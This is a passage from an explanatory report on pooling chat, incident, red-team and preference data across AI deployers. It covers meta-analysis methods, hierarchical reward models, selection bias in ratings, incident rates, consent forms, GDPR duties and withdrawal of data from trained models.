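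The platform itself may be affordable. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, the US National Cancer Institute spent about $130,000 adapting an existing data-sharing system to accept more studies, then about $17,000 and three months adding one. At those prices, a system for twenty deployers would cost about $470,000, slightly less than the annotation contract that Lambert describes as small. But chat logs may be harder to prepare than a finished study, and the estimate excludes the cost of updating them.

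The trial platforms' rules suit incident and red-team data better than preference data. An analyst studying pooled incident reports could work much as a medical researcher does, by proposing a question, counting failures in a secure workspace and taking away a table of results. The same procedure would work for measuring which red-team attacks succeed against which models. Preference data is mainly used for training, so a developer would want to take a trained model out of the workspace, and that model might reproduce parts of the conversations it had learned from.

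Training also conflicts with the usual limits on how shared data may be used. YODA's agreement prohibits commercial use, and companies on Vivli have refused requests because they judged the purpose to be commercial. Many of the developers and deployers who would train on a pool sell products based on their models. They would need an agreement that allows commercial training and specifies which models they may train, who may receive those models, and what happens to a model if a contributor later withdraws its data.

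## How can data collected in different ways be analysed together?

Medical researchers have spent decades developing methods to combine studies that enrolled different patients and measured them in different ways. In a participant-level meta-analysis, they use the original records from all the studies to estimate one quantity, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Analysts of pooled AI data could use the same methods to estimate how often users prefer cautious answers or how often an attack succeeds, and to detect when an average is meaningless.

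### Making the records comparable

Researchers pooling malaria trials could apply one definition of malnutrition to every patient because they had the original records. Such records also let analysts standardise the inclusion criteria and the statistical method, according to *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis*. Analysts pooling data from AI deployers might exclude every deployer's internal test conversations and calculate all failure rates the same way.

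Ratings are harder to harmonise. If one deployer uses thumbs up or down and another uses five stars, the easiest solution is to choose a cut-off and convert the stars to thumbs. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook published by the medical review network Cochrane, warns that this kind of conversion loses information and that the cut-off may be arbitrary.

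In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers, then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the same ratings collapsed into two categories, with neutral ones dropped. A pool should therefore store each rating as the user gave it, alongside any converted version.

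Analysts can then combine the data in two stages or one. In a two-stage analysis, they calculate a result for each source and then combine the results. In a one-stage analysis, they fit a single statistical model to all the records, accounting for which source each record came from. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Two-stage or not two-stage?* that the two procedures give very similar answers under the same assumptions, unless most sources have very few people or fewer than about ten events. For example, when two analyses of 25 vitamin D trials disagreed, the cause was the formula for estimating how much the trials differed, not the number of stages.

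A two-stage analysis would suit preference data, because most deployers would have plenty of ratings and a hospital could calculate its result in-house. A one-stage analysis would usually be safer for incident data, because incidents are rare. Across seven trials with few events, treatment multiplied the odds of the event by an estimated 1.31 in the two-stage analysis and 1.91 in the one-stage analysis, though both estimates were very uncertain.

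### Why adding up raw counts can mislead

The simplest way to combine records is to add them up as if they all came from one source, but this can reverse a finding. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, re-examined 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A meta-analysis that compared patients within each trial had found about 43% higher odds of a heart attack on the drug. When Rücker and Schumacher added up all the patients, 0.55% of those on the drug had a heart attack, compared with 0.59% of the others, so the drug looked slightly protective. Many of the trials put most of their patients on the drug and followed them only briefly, which left little time for heart attacks.

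The harm itself was disputed, since a re-analysis found smaller increases that were mostly not statistically significant. Reversals are also uncommon in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher found nine in 157 meta-analyses, and none of the nine involved a significant effect. Deployers' data would be more prone to them, because nobody spreads model versions evenly across deployers as a trial spreads treatments across patients. In this invented example, two deployers are moving from an old version of a model to a new one:

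| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app | 90 failures in 90,000 conversations (0.10%) | 5 in 10,000 (0.05%) |
| Companion app | 100 in 10,000 (1.00%) | 720 in 90,000 (0.80%) |
| Added together | 190 in 100,000 (0.19%) | 725 in 100,000 (0.73%) |

The new version fails less often at both deployers, but in the combined totals it appears to fail nearly four times as often as the old one. This happens because the companion app's users raise riskier subjects and the app has moved most of its traffic to the new version. Comparing the versions within each deployer before combining the results would avoid this mistake.

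### Two deployers that disagree

When data from several deployers is simply pooled, the result depends heavily on which deployer contributed the most. Suppose the more cautious of two answers is preferred by 800 of 1,000 users at deployer A and 300 of 1,000 at deployer B. Simple pooling gives 1,100 of 2,000, or 55%. If A had contributed 10,000 ratings with the same 80% preference, the pooled figure would have been 75%.

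A meta-analysis starts by putting each deployer's result on the log-odds scale, where p is the share preferring caution:

y = ln(p / (1 − p)), with sampling variance v = 1/(number preferring caution) + 1/(number not)

A's result is y = 1.39 with v = 0.00625, and B's is y = −0.85 with v = 0.00476. Zero on this scale means an even split.

A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every deployer has the same true value and that the results differ only by chance. It weights each result by its precision:

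w = 1/v, and mean = Σwy / Σw

The weights are 160 for A and 210 for B, so the weighted mean is 0.12, which corresponds to 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 56%. The interval is this narrow only because the analysis ignores the large difference between the deployers. Deeks and colleagues warn that a fixed-effect average may describe an effect that does not exist in any population.

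Cochran's Q tests whether chance could explain the gulf. For K sources:

Q = Σw(y − mean)²

If only chance were at work, Q would be around K − 1, which is 1 here. It is 453. I-squared (I²) converts this into the percentage of the variation between results that is due to heterogeneity, meaning real differences between sources rather than chance:

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q = 452 / 453 = 99.8%

When Q is smaller than K − 1, analysts set I² to zero. Tau-squared (τ²) estimates the variance of the true values themselves. The oldest common formula is:

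τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 452 / 181.6 = 2.49

A random-effects analysis assumes that each deployer has its own true value, drawn from a wider distribution, and estimates the mean of that distribution. The weights become 1/(v + τ²). τ² is much larger than either value of v, so A and B now count almost equally. The estimated mean is 0.27 (57%), with a standard error of 1.12.

The usual 95% interval runs from 13% to 92%. A stricter method, which allows for the uncertainty in τ², gives an interval from almost 0% to almost 100%. Deeks and colleagues warn that neither method works well with two studies, because two results are very little evidence of how much a whole population of sources varies. An analyst should report 80% at A and 30% at B, and try to find out why they differ.

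A high I² alone would not justify that much concern. Suppose two deployers each had 100,000 ratings, with 52% preferring caution at one and 50% at the other. I² would be 98.8%, almost as high as for A and B, because chance accounts for very little of the difference between such large samples. But τ, the square root of τ², would be only 0.06, compared with 1.58 for A and B. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* recommends reporting τ for this reason, since it measures the differences on the same scale as the results. Deployers often have far more records than trials have patients, so high values of I² would be very common in a pool.

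With more deployers, analysts can also calculate a prediction interval, the range in which a new deployer's true value would probably fall:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean and t depends on the number of sources. For twenty large deployers with a mean of 0.27 and a τ of 0.5, the confidence interval for the average would be about 51% to 62%, but the prediction interval would be about 31% to 79%. The prediction interval matters more to a company deciding whether to adopt a model trained on the pool, because the company doesn't know where in that range its own users fall.

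### Reward models with a term for each deployer

The Bradley–Terry formula also uses log-odds. It sets the log-odds that someone prefers answer a to answer b equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. A reward model trained on A's and B's ratings, without labels showing the source of each rating, would learn a difference of about 0.20, the log-odds of 55%, and so mispredict the preferences of both groups of users.

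A hierarchical reward model adds a term for each deployer j:

log-odds of preferring a to b = r(a) − r(b) + d_j × (c(a) − c(b))

Here c is how cautious an answer is, and d_j is how much more deployer j's users value caution than average. If c is 1 for the cautious answer and 0 for the other, the shared gap is 0.27, and d_j is about 1.12 for deployer A and −1.12 for deployer B. The deployer's term has to multiply some feature of the answers, because a constant added to both answers' scores would cancel out when they are compared.

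Real answers differ in many ways besides caution. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a method that learns the relevant features from all groups' data together, then gives each group its own weights for those features. Groups that want the same feature in an answer end up with similar weights for it.

A small deployer may have too few ratings for a reliable estimate of its own term. Partial pooling deals with this by blending the deployer's own result with the overall mean:

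blended estimate = ω × own result + (1 − ω) × mean, where ω = τ² / (τ² + v)

Suppose the mean across many deployers is 0.27, or 57%, and τ is 0.5. Three new deployers join, and 90% of the ratings at each favour the cautious answer.

| Ratings | Weight on the deployer's own result (ω) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 89% |

The estimate stays close to the mean after ten ratings but depends almost entirely on the ratings after a thousand. For A and B, τ² is so large that ω exceeds 0.99, and the method barely changes either one.

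Partial pooling reduces the overall error across deployers, but it can make the estimate for an unusual deployer less accurate. If the deployer with ten ratings is a crisis helpline, its users' preference for caution may well be real, and shrinking its estimate towards the average of all deployers would then understate that preference. Analysts could reduce this problem by shrinking the estimate towards those of other health services instead.

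*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested partial pooling on individual raters. In the PRISM dataset, people score answers from 0 to 100, but some use only part of the scale. Raj fitted a separate conversion from the reward model's scores to the ratings of each of 1,394 people. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.7 with separate conversions and 23.3 with partial pooling, so most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately.

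The method did not improve predictions of which of two answers a rater preferred, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change the order of the answers. The method corrects for harsh raters, but a pool would still need terms like d_j for users who want different things. The gains also depended on the underlying model. In one test with three Llama models, two got worse.

### Hidden context

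*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. The paper proves that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The score does not reflect how much an answer matters to the people who prefer it.

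Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information a minor nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at +10. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grants. But users prefer the response without the information in four comparisons out of five, so the model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Similarly, training on pooled data dominated by a few large deployers could remove a behaviour that a small deployer's users depend on.

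Raters' instructions can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and both together, then checked how often each model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one.

| Training data | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
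|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the reward model predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers used a score near the bottom of the range. An answer that one set of raters would love and the other would hate therefore scored badly. This roughly halved the failures without anyone labelling the instructions. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave. Deployers who pool their data could avoid much of the problem by recording what each of them asked its raters to do.

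### Differences between groups of people

Ali and colleagues found that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These differences carried over into training. In each comparison, models trained on one group's ratings differed from models trained on the other's by about 3 to 5 percentage points on the quality rated.

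Demographic labels still explain little about any one person. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within each group. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, could predict how people used the rating scale. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one of the two measures. Replacing rater or deployer identifiers with demographic labels would therefore do little to improve a pool, which also weakens the case for collecting sensitive details such as ethnicity.

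Before treating a gap between deployers as a difference in values, analysts should rule out more mundane causes.

| Possible cause | How to check | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' values | See whether the gap remains when both groups judge the same answers under identical conditions | Keep a separate term for each deployer |
| Instructions to raters | Give some raters at each deployer the other's instructions | Train a separate score for each objective |
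| Interface | Vary the display at random within one deployer | Adjust for the effect, or set aside the affected votes |
| Model version | Compare only answers from the same version | Add a term for the version |

These checks need some overlap between deployers. If A told all its raters to choose the safest answer and B told all its raters to choose the most useful, no statistical method could determine how much of the gap between 80% and 30% came from the instructions. The easiest way to create overlap would be for every deployer to show the same few hundred prompts and answers to some of its users. The interface deserves particular attention, because the speed at which answers appeared strongly affected votes on compar:IA.

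### What analysts cannot repair afterwards

Analysts cannot recover system prompts that a deployer never saved. They could guess the deployer's rules from the conversation, but they could not check the guess. Public incident databases also lack activity logs and information about agents' tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so researchers can use them to count broad types of harm but seldom to find a cause.

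Users who never rate anything leave a bigger gap in the data. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of the ratings were positive but the estimated share of satisfactory answers was 83%. Dissatisfied users had been much more likely to respond.

Suppose a deployer has 1,000 conversations, of which 30 received a thumbs up and 70 a thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users both rate 10% of the time, then 300 users were satisfied and 700 were not. But if satisfied users rate 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 28%, then 750 were satisfied and 250 were not. Both cases produce the same ratings, so the true share of satisfied users could be 30% or 75%. Adding data from more deployers with the same problem would narrow the margin of error but would not correct for unequal rating rates.

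Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased feedback on a dataset with known quality scores. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside information were off by 22 to 33 points, while a model given rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13. They say operators can get these assumptions from any feedback channel. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone don't provide them, as the example shows, so a deployer would need a separate check. It could ask a random sample of users for a rating and follow up with those who don't respond, or have reviewers judge a random sample of unrated conversations.

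### Incident counts without usage totals

Comparing incident rates across deployers requires dividing each deployer's incident count by its amount of use. If one deployer reports 12 incidents in two million conversations and another reports 3 in 100,000, their rates are 6 and 30 per million conversations. The second deployer's rate is five times as high, even though it reported fewer incidents. Without the conversation totals, an analyst would probably investigate the first deployer instead.

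Medical researchers use person-years for this. Deeks and colleagues give the example of 85 strokes over 2,836 person-years, a rate of 0.03 strokes per person-year. They caution that such rates assume a constant risk across people and over time. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because a single question about a recipe carries much less risk than an all-night conversation with someone in distress. Agents may need different denominators, such as tasks completed or actions taken on outside systems.

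Usage totals also help analysts learn from deployers with no incidents. A deployer that has seen none in 1,000 conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a deployer that has seen none in a million conversations, the upper limit is about 3 in a million. If both reported only "none", analysts could not tell these two cases apart.

Public databases have no such totals, and their reliance on the press skews the counts towards large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any US-listed company in the study except Alphabet. That could be due to dangerous products, a very large number of users or close attention from journalists, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

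The databases count different things. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards that could plausibly lead to harm. Both sometimes combine several related events into one entry. A pool's members would need to agree on what counts as one incident, how hard to look for incidents, and which measure of use to report every month.

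### Disagreement and a common safety floor

Analysts usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote before training. Ali and colleagues compared this with other approaches and found that keeping every rating reduced the trained models' toxicity by about 24 percentage points, compared with 16 for a majority vote and 4 for using only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating leaves more records to train on, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging the ratings gave a reduction of 23 points with only one record per answer, so majority voting probably discards useful information. An AI judge scored the toxicity and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

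Who disagreed can also matter, depending on the purpose of the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's own judgement to more cases, providing evidence about a fact such as whether an answer is harmful, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. If a minority group has very different preferences, a developer that only wants its own judgement extended has no particular reason to treat the group separately. A developer that wants raters to provide evidence or represent the public may need to give the group's ratings extra weight, which is possible only if the data still show who disagreed.

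The argument for a common safety floor is that user ratings leave out other people the model can harm. A deployer's users may rate a model highly for finding a stranger's home address or writing a convincing scam, but the stranger and the scam's victims don't get to rate it. A deployer-specific term would learn to please those users. Letting any one deployer's users lower the model's standards would also be risky because developers can't recall open weights.

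Some evidence suggests that people broadly agree on such a floor. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 participants compared answers to adversarial prompts and mostly preferred versions rewritten to reduce risk. Preferences did not differ significantly by location, language or experience, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed real differences. Participants whose first language was South Asian were an estimated 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer version, a gap that a larger study might confirm.

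A floor should therefore be narrow. It should cover severe harm to other people and immediate danger to the user, and leave out matters such as rudeness, on which Ali and colleagues' participants differed. In a hierarchical reward model, developers could build the floor by allowing no deployer term on the prompts it covers and taking the shared score from trained reviewers who follow one written rule. Each deployer's term could vary on all other prompts. Some prompts will still be hard to classify. For example, a drug charity may want the model to explain which doses are less dangerous, while a school may want it to refuse. The pool should publish each deployer's result separately for such prompts, so that the developer can see the disagreement before deciding whether the floor should cover them.

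## What consent would pooling need?

A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot about a rash expects the clinic to keep a record of the conversation, but probably doesn't expect an outside developer to train a model on it. Medical researchers have developed several forms of consent for a similar problem, which arises when they want to use patients' records in studies that hadn't been planned when the patients agreed to take part.

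### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

| | What the participant learns | What happens when a new use comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One study's purpose, methods, risks and organisers | Researchers ask again |
| Broad consent | The kinds of research and recipients that may follow | Researchers go ahead if the use fits the description |
| Dynamic consent | Each new study, through a website or app | The participant accepts or refuses, and can change earlier choices |

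With specific consent, a pool would have to contact every user before each new training project. Broad consent requires asking users only once, but they have to trust someone else to judge later uses of their data. Dynamic consent gives people the most control, but the pool needs a way to reach them, and many chatbots don't require an account.

*A New Paradigm for Fueling AI for the Public Good*, by Frazier in The Regulatory Review, proposes a system of "data donors" in which recipients are vetted and donors keep control over their consent and can easily withdraw. In Frazier's hypothetical example, a donor gets an email naming the shoe start-up and the university research cluster that received her workout data.

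The form of consent may affect participation less than expected. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson et al., 2017) surveyed 13,000 people from 11 US health systems about a hypothetical store of samples and health data. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions. The most restrictive offered a menu of choices with controlled access, and the least restrictive asked for broad consent with open access. About 66% were willing to join, and the version made no difference. But only 16% of those invited responded, and saying yes committed them to nothing. White and better-educated people were more willing, so a pool of volunteers might under-represent everyone else.

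### When US researchers can do without consent

The Common Rule, the US regulation on federally supported research with people, has included a formal broad consent option since its last major revision. The consent form must describe the types of research, the information involved, who might receive it and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. If participants won't be told about each study, the form must include a statement that they won't be, and that they might have refused some of the studies. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable data, so an institution that offers broad consent has to keep track of every refusal.

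Much research on existing records never reaches this stage, because the Common Rule covers information only if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. Once a hospital has removed identifying details, researchers can use the records without consent, even if a patient refused. A separate exemption covers researchers who see identifiable records but do not write down anything identifying, contact anyone or try to re-identify anyone.

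A company that studies its own chat logs to improve a product usually falls outside the Common Rule, although a university team analysing the same logs might not. The Common Rule would therefore often allow American deployers to pool de-identified conversations without anyone's consent. State privacy laws, health privacy law and the deployer's own promises may still prevent it. The approach also assumes de-identification works, which is doubtful for free text.

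### Who is responsible under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only follows a controller's instructions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, expects AI development to involve successive or joint controllers. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises settling these roles before anyone uses the data. For a pool, they might look like this:

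| Step | Likely controller | Legal basis that could hold |
|---|---|---|
| A user writes to a deployer | The deployer, or its business customer if the deployer only runs the service | A contract with the user, for answering the question |
| The deployer contributes the conversation | The deployer, perhaps jointly with the pool | Consent or legitimate interest |
| The pool cleans and analyses it | The pool and its members jointly, if they set the purposes together | Consent or legitimate interest |
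| A developer trains on it | The developer | Consent that covers this use, or legitimate interest |
| Another deployer runs the trained model | That deployer | Its own basis, plus a check on how the developer obtained the data |

The check in the last row applies if the model still contains personal data. The EDPB expects a deployer to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained such a model unlawfully. A badly run pool could therefore cause legal trouble for companies that never contributed to it.

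A contract with the user won't cover pooling, because the deployer can answer the user's questions without pooling their data. Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR's recitals allow people to consent to whole areas of scientific research, much like broad consent in medicine, but it's doubtful that training a commercial model would count as scientific research.

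A controller that relies on legitimate interest doesn't need consent, but it must pass a three-part test. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The EDPB's examples of possible interests include developing a conversational agent and improving threat detection, so a pool could probably pass the first part.

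Necessity is harder to show. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the developer can achieve the same purpose without it. If the comparison proposed earlier showed that training on AI-generated records made a model just as safe as training on deployers' records, the developer could hardly argue that it needed real users' conversations.

When regulators weigh the two sides' interests, they consider what users could reasonably expect. A user who deals directly with a deployer may expect it to fix its own chatbot. The EDPB considers whether the data will only personalise that user's service or change the model for all customers. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify data use on that company's scale, especially where the user is a child.

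Incident reports would probably do best on this test. They are few, they have a narrow safety purpose, and a deployer can often write one without the user's name or exact words. Red-team records mostly come from testers, whom the deployer can ask for consent in advance. Preference data would do worst, because it requires large numbers of ordinary conversations and its safety benefit is harder to separate from the commercial benefit of a more popular product.

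### New purposes and sensitive data

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a deployer that collected conversations to answer questions can use them for something else only if it has consent or can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the deployer's relationship with the user, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and any safeguards. Checking logs for failures of the same chatbot is close to the original purpose, but giving them to another company to train a model for general release is much further from it. The EDPB's opinion left this question to national regulators.

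The GDPR also prohibits the use of special categories of data, such as data about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions, unless an exception applies. The EDPB quotes a ruling in the Meta case that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. If one conversation in a hundred mentions the user's illness, a batch of 500 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one that does.

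A deployer could ask users for explicit consent, which is one of the exceptions, or filter out sensitive conversations before contributing data. But filtering would also remove many of the conversations most useful for safety, such as those in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article recognising legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, which they said would give businesses too little certainty. On 21 October the member states agreed a position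 that restored the article.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new text would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop or operate AI without asking for consent. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that this would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including old chats and data about people who were never customers. KIberblick reads the text more narrowly and expects that companies would still have to weigh users' interests against their own. The courts would probably have to settle the point.

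The right to object has also become weaker. The Commission's version made the right unconditional, according to a Council of the EU paper. The member states' version refers to the existing right in the GDPR, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and a company can sometimes override their objection.

Two other provisions would matter to a pool. One would allow sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Stray remarks about health in preference data might qualify, but a collection of incidents involving distressed users would not, because the pool would have gathered them on purpose. If a pool was unable to delete such data, it could hardly keep it from third parties, because the pool exists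 to share data.

The other provision concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A developer might then receive conversations after the deployer removed the names, without taking on a controller's duties. But users often describe themselves in conversations, which could still identify them, and a pool acting as a processor would remain under the GDPR even if they could not be identified.

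None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's groups were still far apart in early October. Anyone designing a pool now should plan for the current rules.

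### People who cannot consent through a user's click

A user who pastes in a message from her sister can agree to share her own words but not her sister's. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the person concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In practice the pool would have no way to contact the sister, so the deployer should remove or replace the sister's details before contributing the conversation. The pool should also accept removal requests from people who never used the chatbot.

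When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, though each country can lower that age to as low as 13. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission said in 2025 that services need separate parental consent before disclosing under-13s' data to others for AI training. A deployer that doesn't know its users' ages can't reliably apply either rule. The simplest approach would be to exclude services aimed at children and any account that appears to belong to a child. The pool would then contain little data on failures that affect children, so specially designed tests would be needed to find them.

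When a bank's staff use an assistant run by an outside deployer, the bank is usually the data controller, and the deployer needs the bank's permission to contribute the staff's conversations. The bank can't consent for its employees, and they may not feel free to refuse. The conversations may also reveal how well an employee does their job. A pool should therefore accept work conversations only if the employer has agreed by contract and the employee can refuse without the employer finding out.

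Annotators and red-teamers know they are producing data, but they may think only one client will use it. Their records can reveal their political views, working speed or repeated mistakes. A red-teamer assigned to pose as a bomb-maker also leaves a transcript that looks alarming to a reader who hasn't seen the assignment. Contracts should state that other companies may receive the work. The pool should replace names with codes and forbid members from using the records to judge an individual's performance.

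### How WildChat asked, and how companies ask

WildChat's users had to agree twice before they could chat. On the opening screen, they agreed that the researchers might collect their messages, the answers, and technical details of their device and connection, for uses that included research, service improvement and product development. They also agreed that the researchers might publish or share the data and keep it for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked them to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". The request was clear, and the pop-up made it hard to overlook that the data might be published.

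The consent was also very broad. *AI Fiction in the Wild* used over 500,000 of the conversations for literary research and found that more than a third involved fiction, including erotica. It reproduces one person's successive versions of a time-travel story, written over several days, and its authors have put the fiction conversations on a public website. The terms that users accepted allow this kind of research, but someone writing a private fantasy may not have imagined it.

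*WildChat* describes no procedure for users to withdraw. They had no accounts, so they would find it hard to prove which conversations were theirs. Yet the researchers acknowledge that scrambled internet addresses and browser details could let others link one user's conversations together. The lack of accounts may have made people more candid without giving them any control over their conversations afterwards.

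Chatbot companies have tended to train on users' conversations unless the user objects. In 2025, OpenAI's policies allowed training on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and excluded business customers' data by default. Even after a user had opted out, clicking thumbs up or down could release the whole conversation for training. Many users would not expect this, and it matters for pooling because a pool of preference data would consist largely of rated conversations.

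In August 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It kept the data for up to five years if they agreed and generally for 30 days if they did not. The change did not apply to business services. Under its Gemini policy at the time, Google could keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after the user deleted them from their account. These terms covered each company's own use of the data and do not amount to permission to give conversations to a pool of other companies.

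Asking people to opt in is fairer but yields much less data. If 5% of users opted in, the twenty deployers in the earlier example would contribute only 10,000 of their 200,000 conversations a month. The rare failure would then appear in the pool once every five months instead of four times a month, no more often than a single deployer would find it by searching all its own logs. Deployers should therefore search for incidents in-house, where legitimate interest is easier to justify, and share reports that leave out the conversation. They could ask for opt-in consent only for the text and ratings used in training.

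### What happens when someone withdraws

If a developer has already trained on a conversation when the user who rated it asks for its removal, the deployer first has to find the record. It could give each contributor a random code at the start, so that people without accounts can still identify their conversations.

The deployer and the pool can then delete the record from their working databases. Deleting it from backups takes longer, but they can set backups to expire on a fixed schedule and make sure nobody restores the record in the meantime. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights before training starts. ShareLM's 24-hour delay before upload follows the same idea, but a pool could wait several weeks.

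Copies are harder to delete. The GDPR requires a controller to pass a deletion request on to recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If members can use the records only in the pool's own workspace, one deletion may be enough. If they have downloaded the data, the pool must trust them to delete it, and nobody can recall a public release. The pool also needs to track what people made from each record. A single complaint may have produced a preference pair, a test and twenty AI-written variations, some of which might repeat the user's details.

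Removing the record's influence from the trained model is the hardest part. The developer can be certain it is gone only by returning to a version from before May and repeating the later training without the record. Post-training takes far less computing than pretraining, but no developer will repeat it for each request. If 50,000 people contributed and 1% withdrew every month, that would mean repeating it 500 times a month. The developer could realistically train the next scheduled release without any of the withdrawn records, so a record might influence the current model for several more months.

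A developer can also try "unlearning", which adjusts the existing weights so that the model stops reproducing particular information. This is faster, but it is hard to prove that it worked. The EDPB warns that a failed attack is evidence only that the model resists that kind of attack. A filter on the model's answers can hide a memorised phone number from ordinary users, but does not remove it from the weights.

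Once the developer has released the weights, full withdrawal is impossible, because existing copies stay in use. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful. If the training was unlawful from the start, however, a regulator can order the developer to erase the data or, in a serious case, the model itself. Data that one contributor shared without proper permission could therefore lead to the erasure of a model trained on everyone's data. Developers would have a better chance of a milder remedy, such as retraining, if they kept each contributor's records separate.

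### Terms for a consent form

A defensible form would be short and separate from the chatbot's general terms. The deployer would show it before collecting anything for the pool and leave every option off by default. It would include these terms:

- The deployer names the pool, links to a current list of members and developers, and promises notice before a new kind of organisation can receive the data.
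- The user chooses separately whether the pool may use conversations to study failures, to build tests, and to train models, including commercial ones. The chatbot works the same whatever the user chooses.
- The form lists what goes into each record, such as the whole conversation, the rating and the model version, and explains that a rating alone does not count as permission.
- A separate, explicit question covers health and other sensitive subjects. If the user declines, the deployer filters out those conversations as well as it can.
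- The user agrees not to contribute other people's private details. Anyone who appears in a conversation can ask for its removal.
- Nothing leaves the deployer for 30 days. The user receives a withdrawal code and can review or delete conversations during that time.
- The pool deletes the original records after two years unless the user renews the consent.
- The form states in plain words that after training the pool can keep a conversation out of future models but cannot remove it from models that people have already downloaded.

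## Can conversations be de-identified well enough to share?

A deployer would need few of these consent terms if it could de-identify its users' conversations, which means removing or altering details so that no record points to a person. American researchers could then use the text without consent under the Common Rule, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Working out who a de-identified record is about is called re-identification.

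### How harmless details add up

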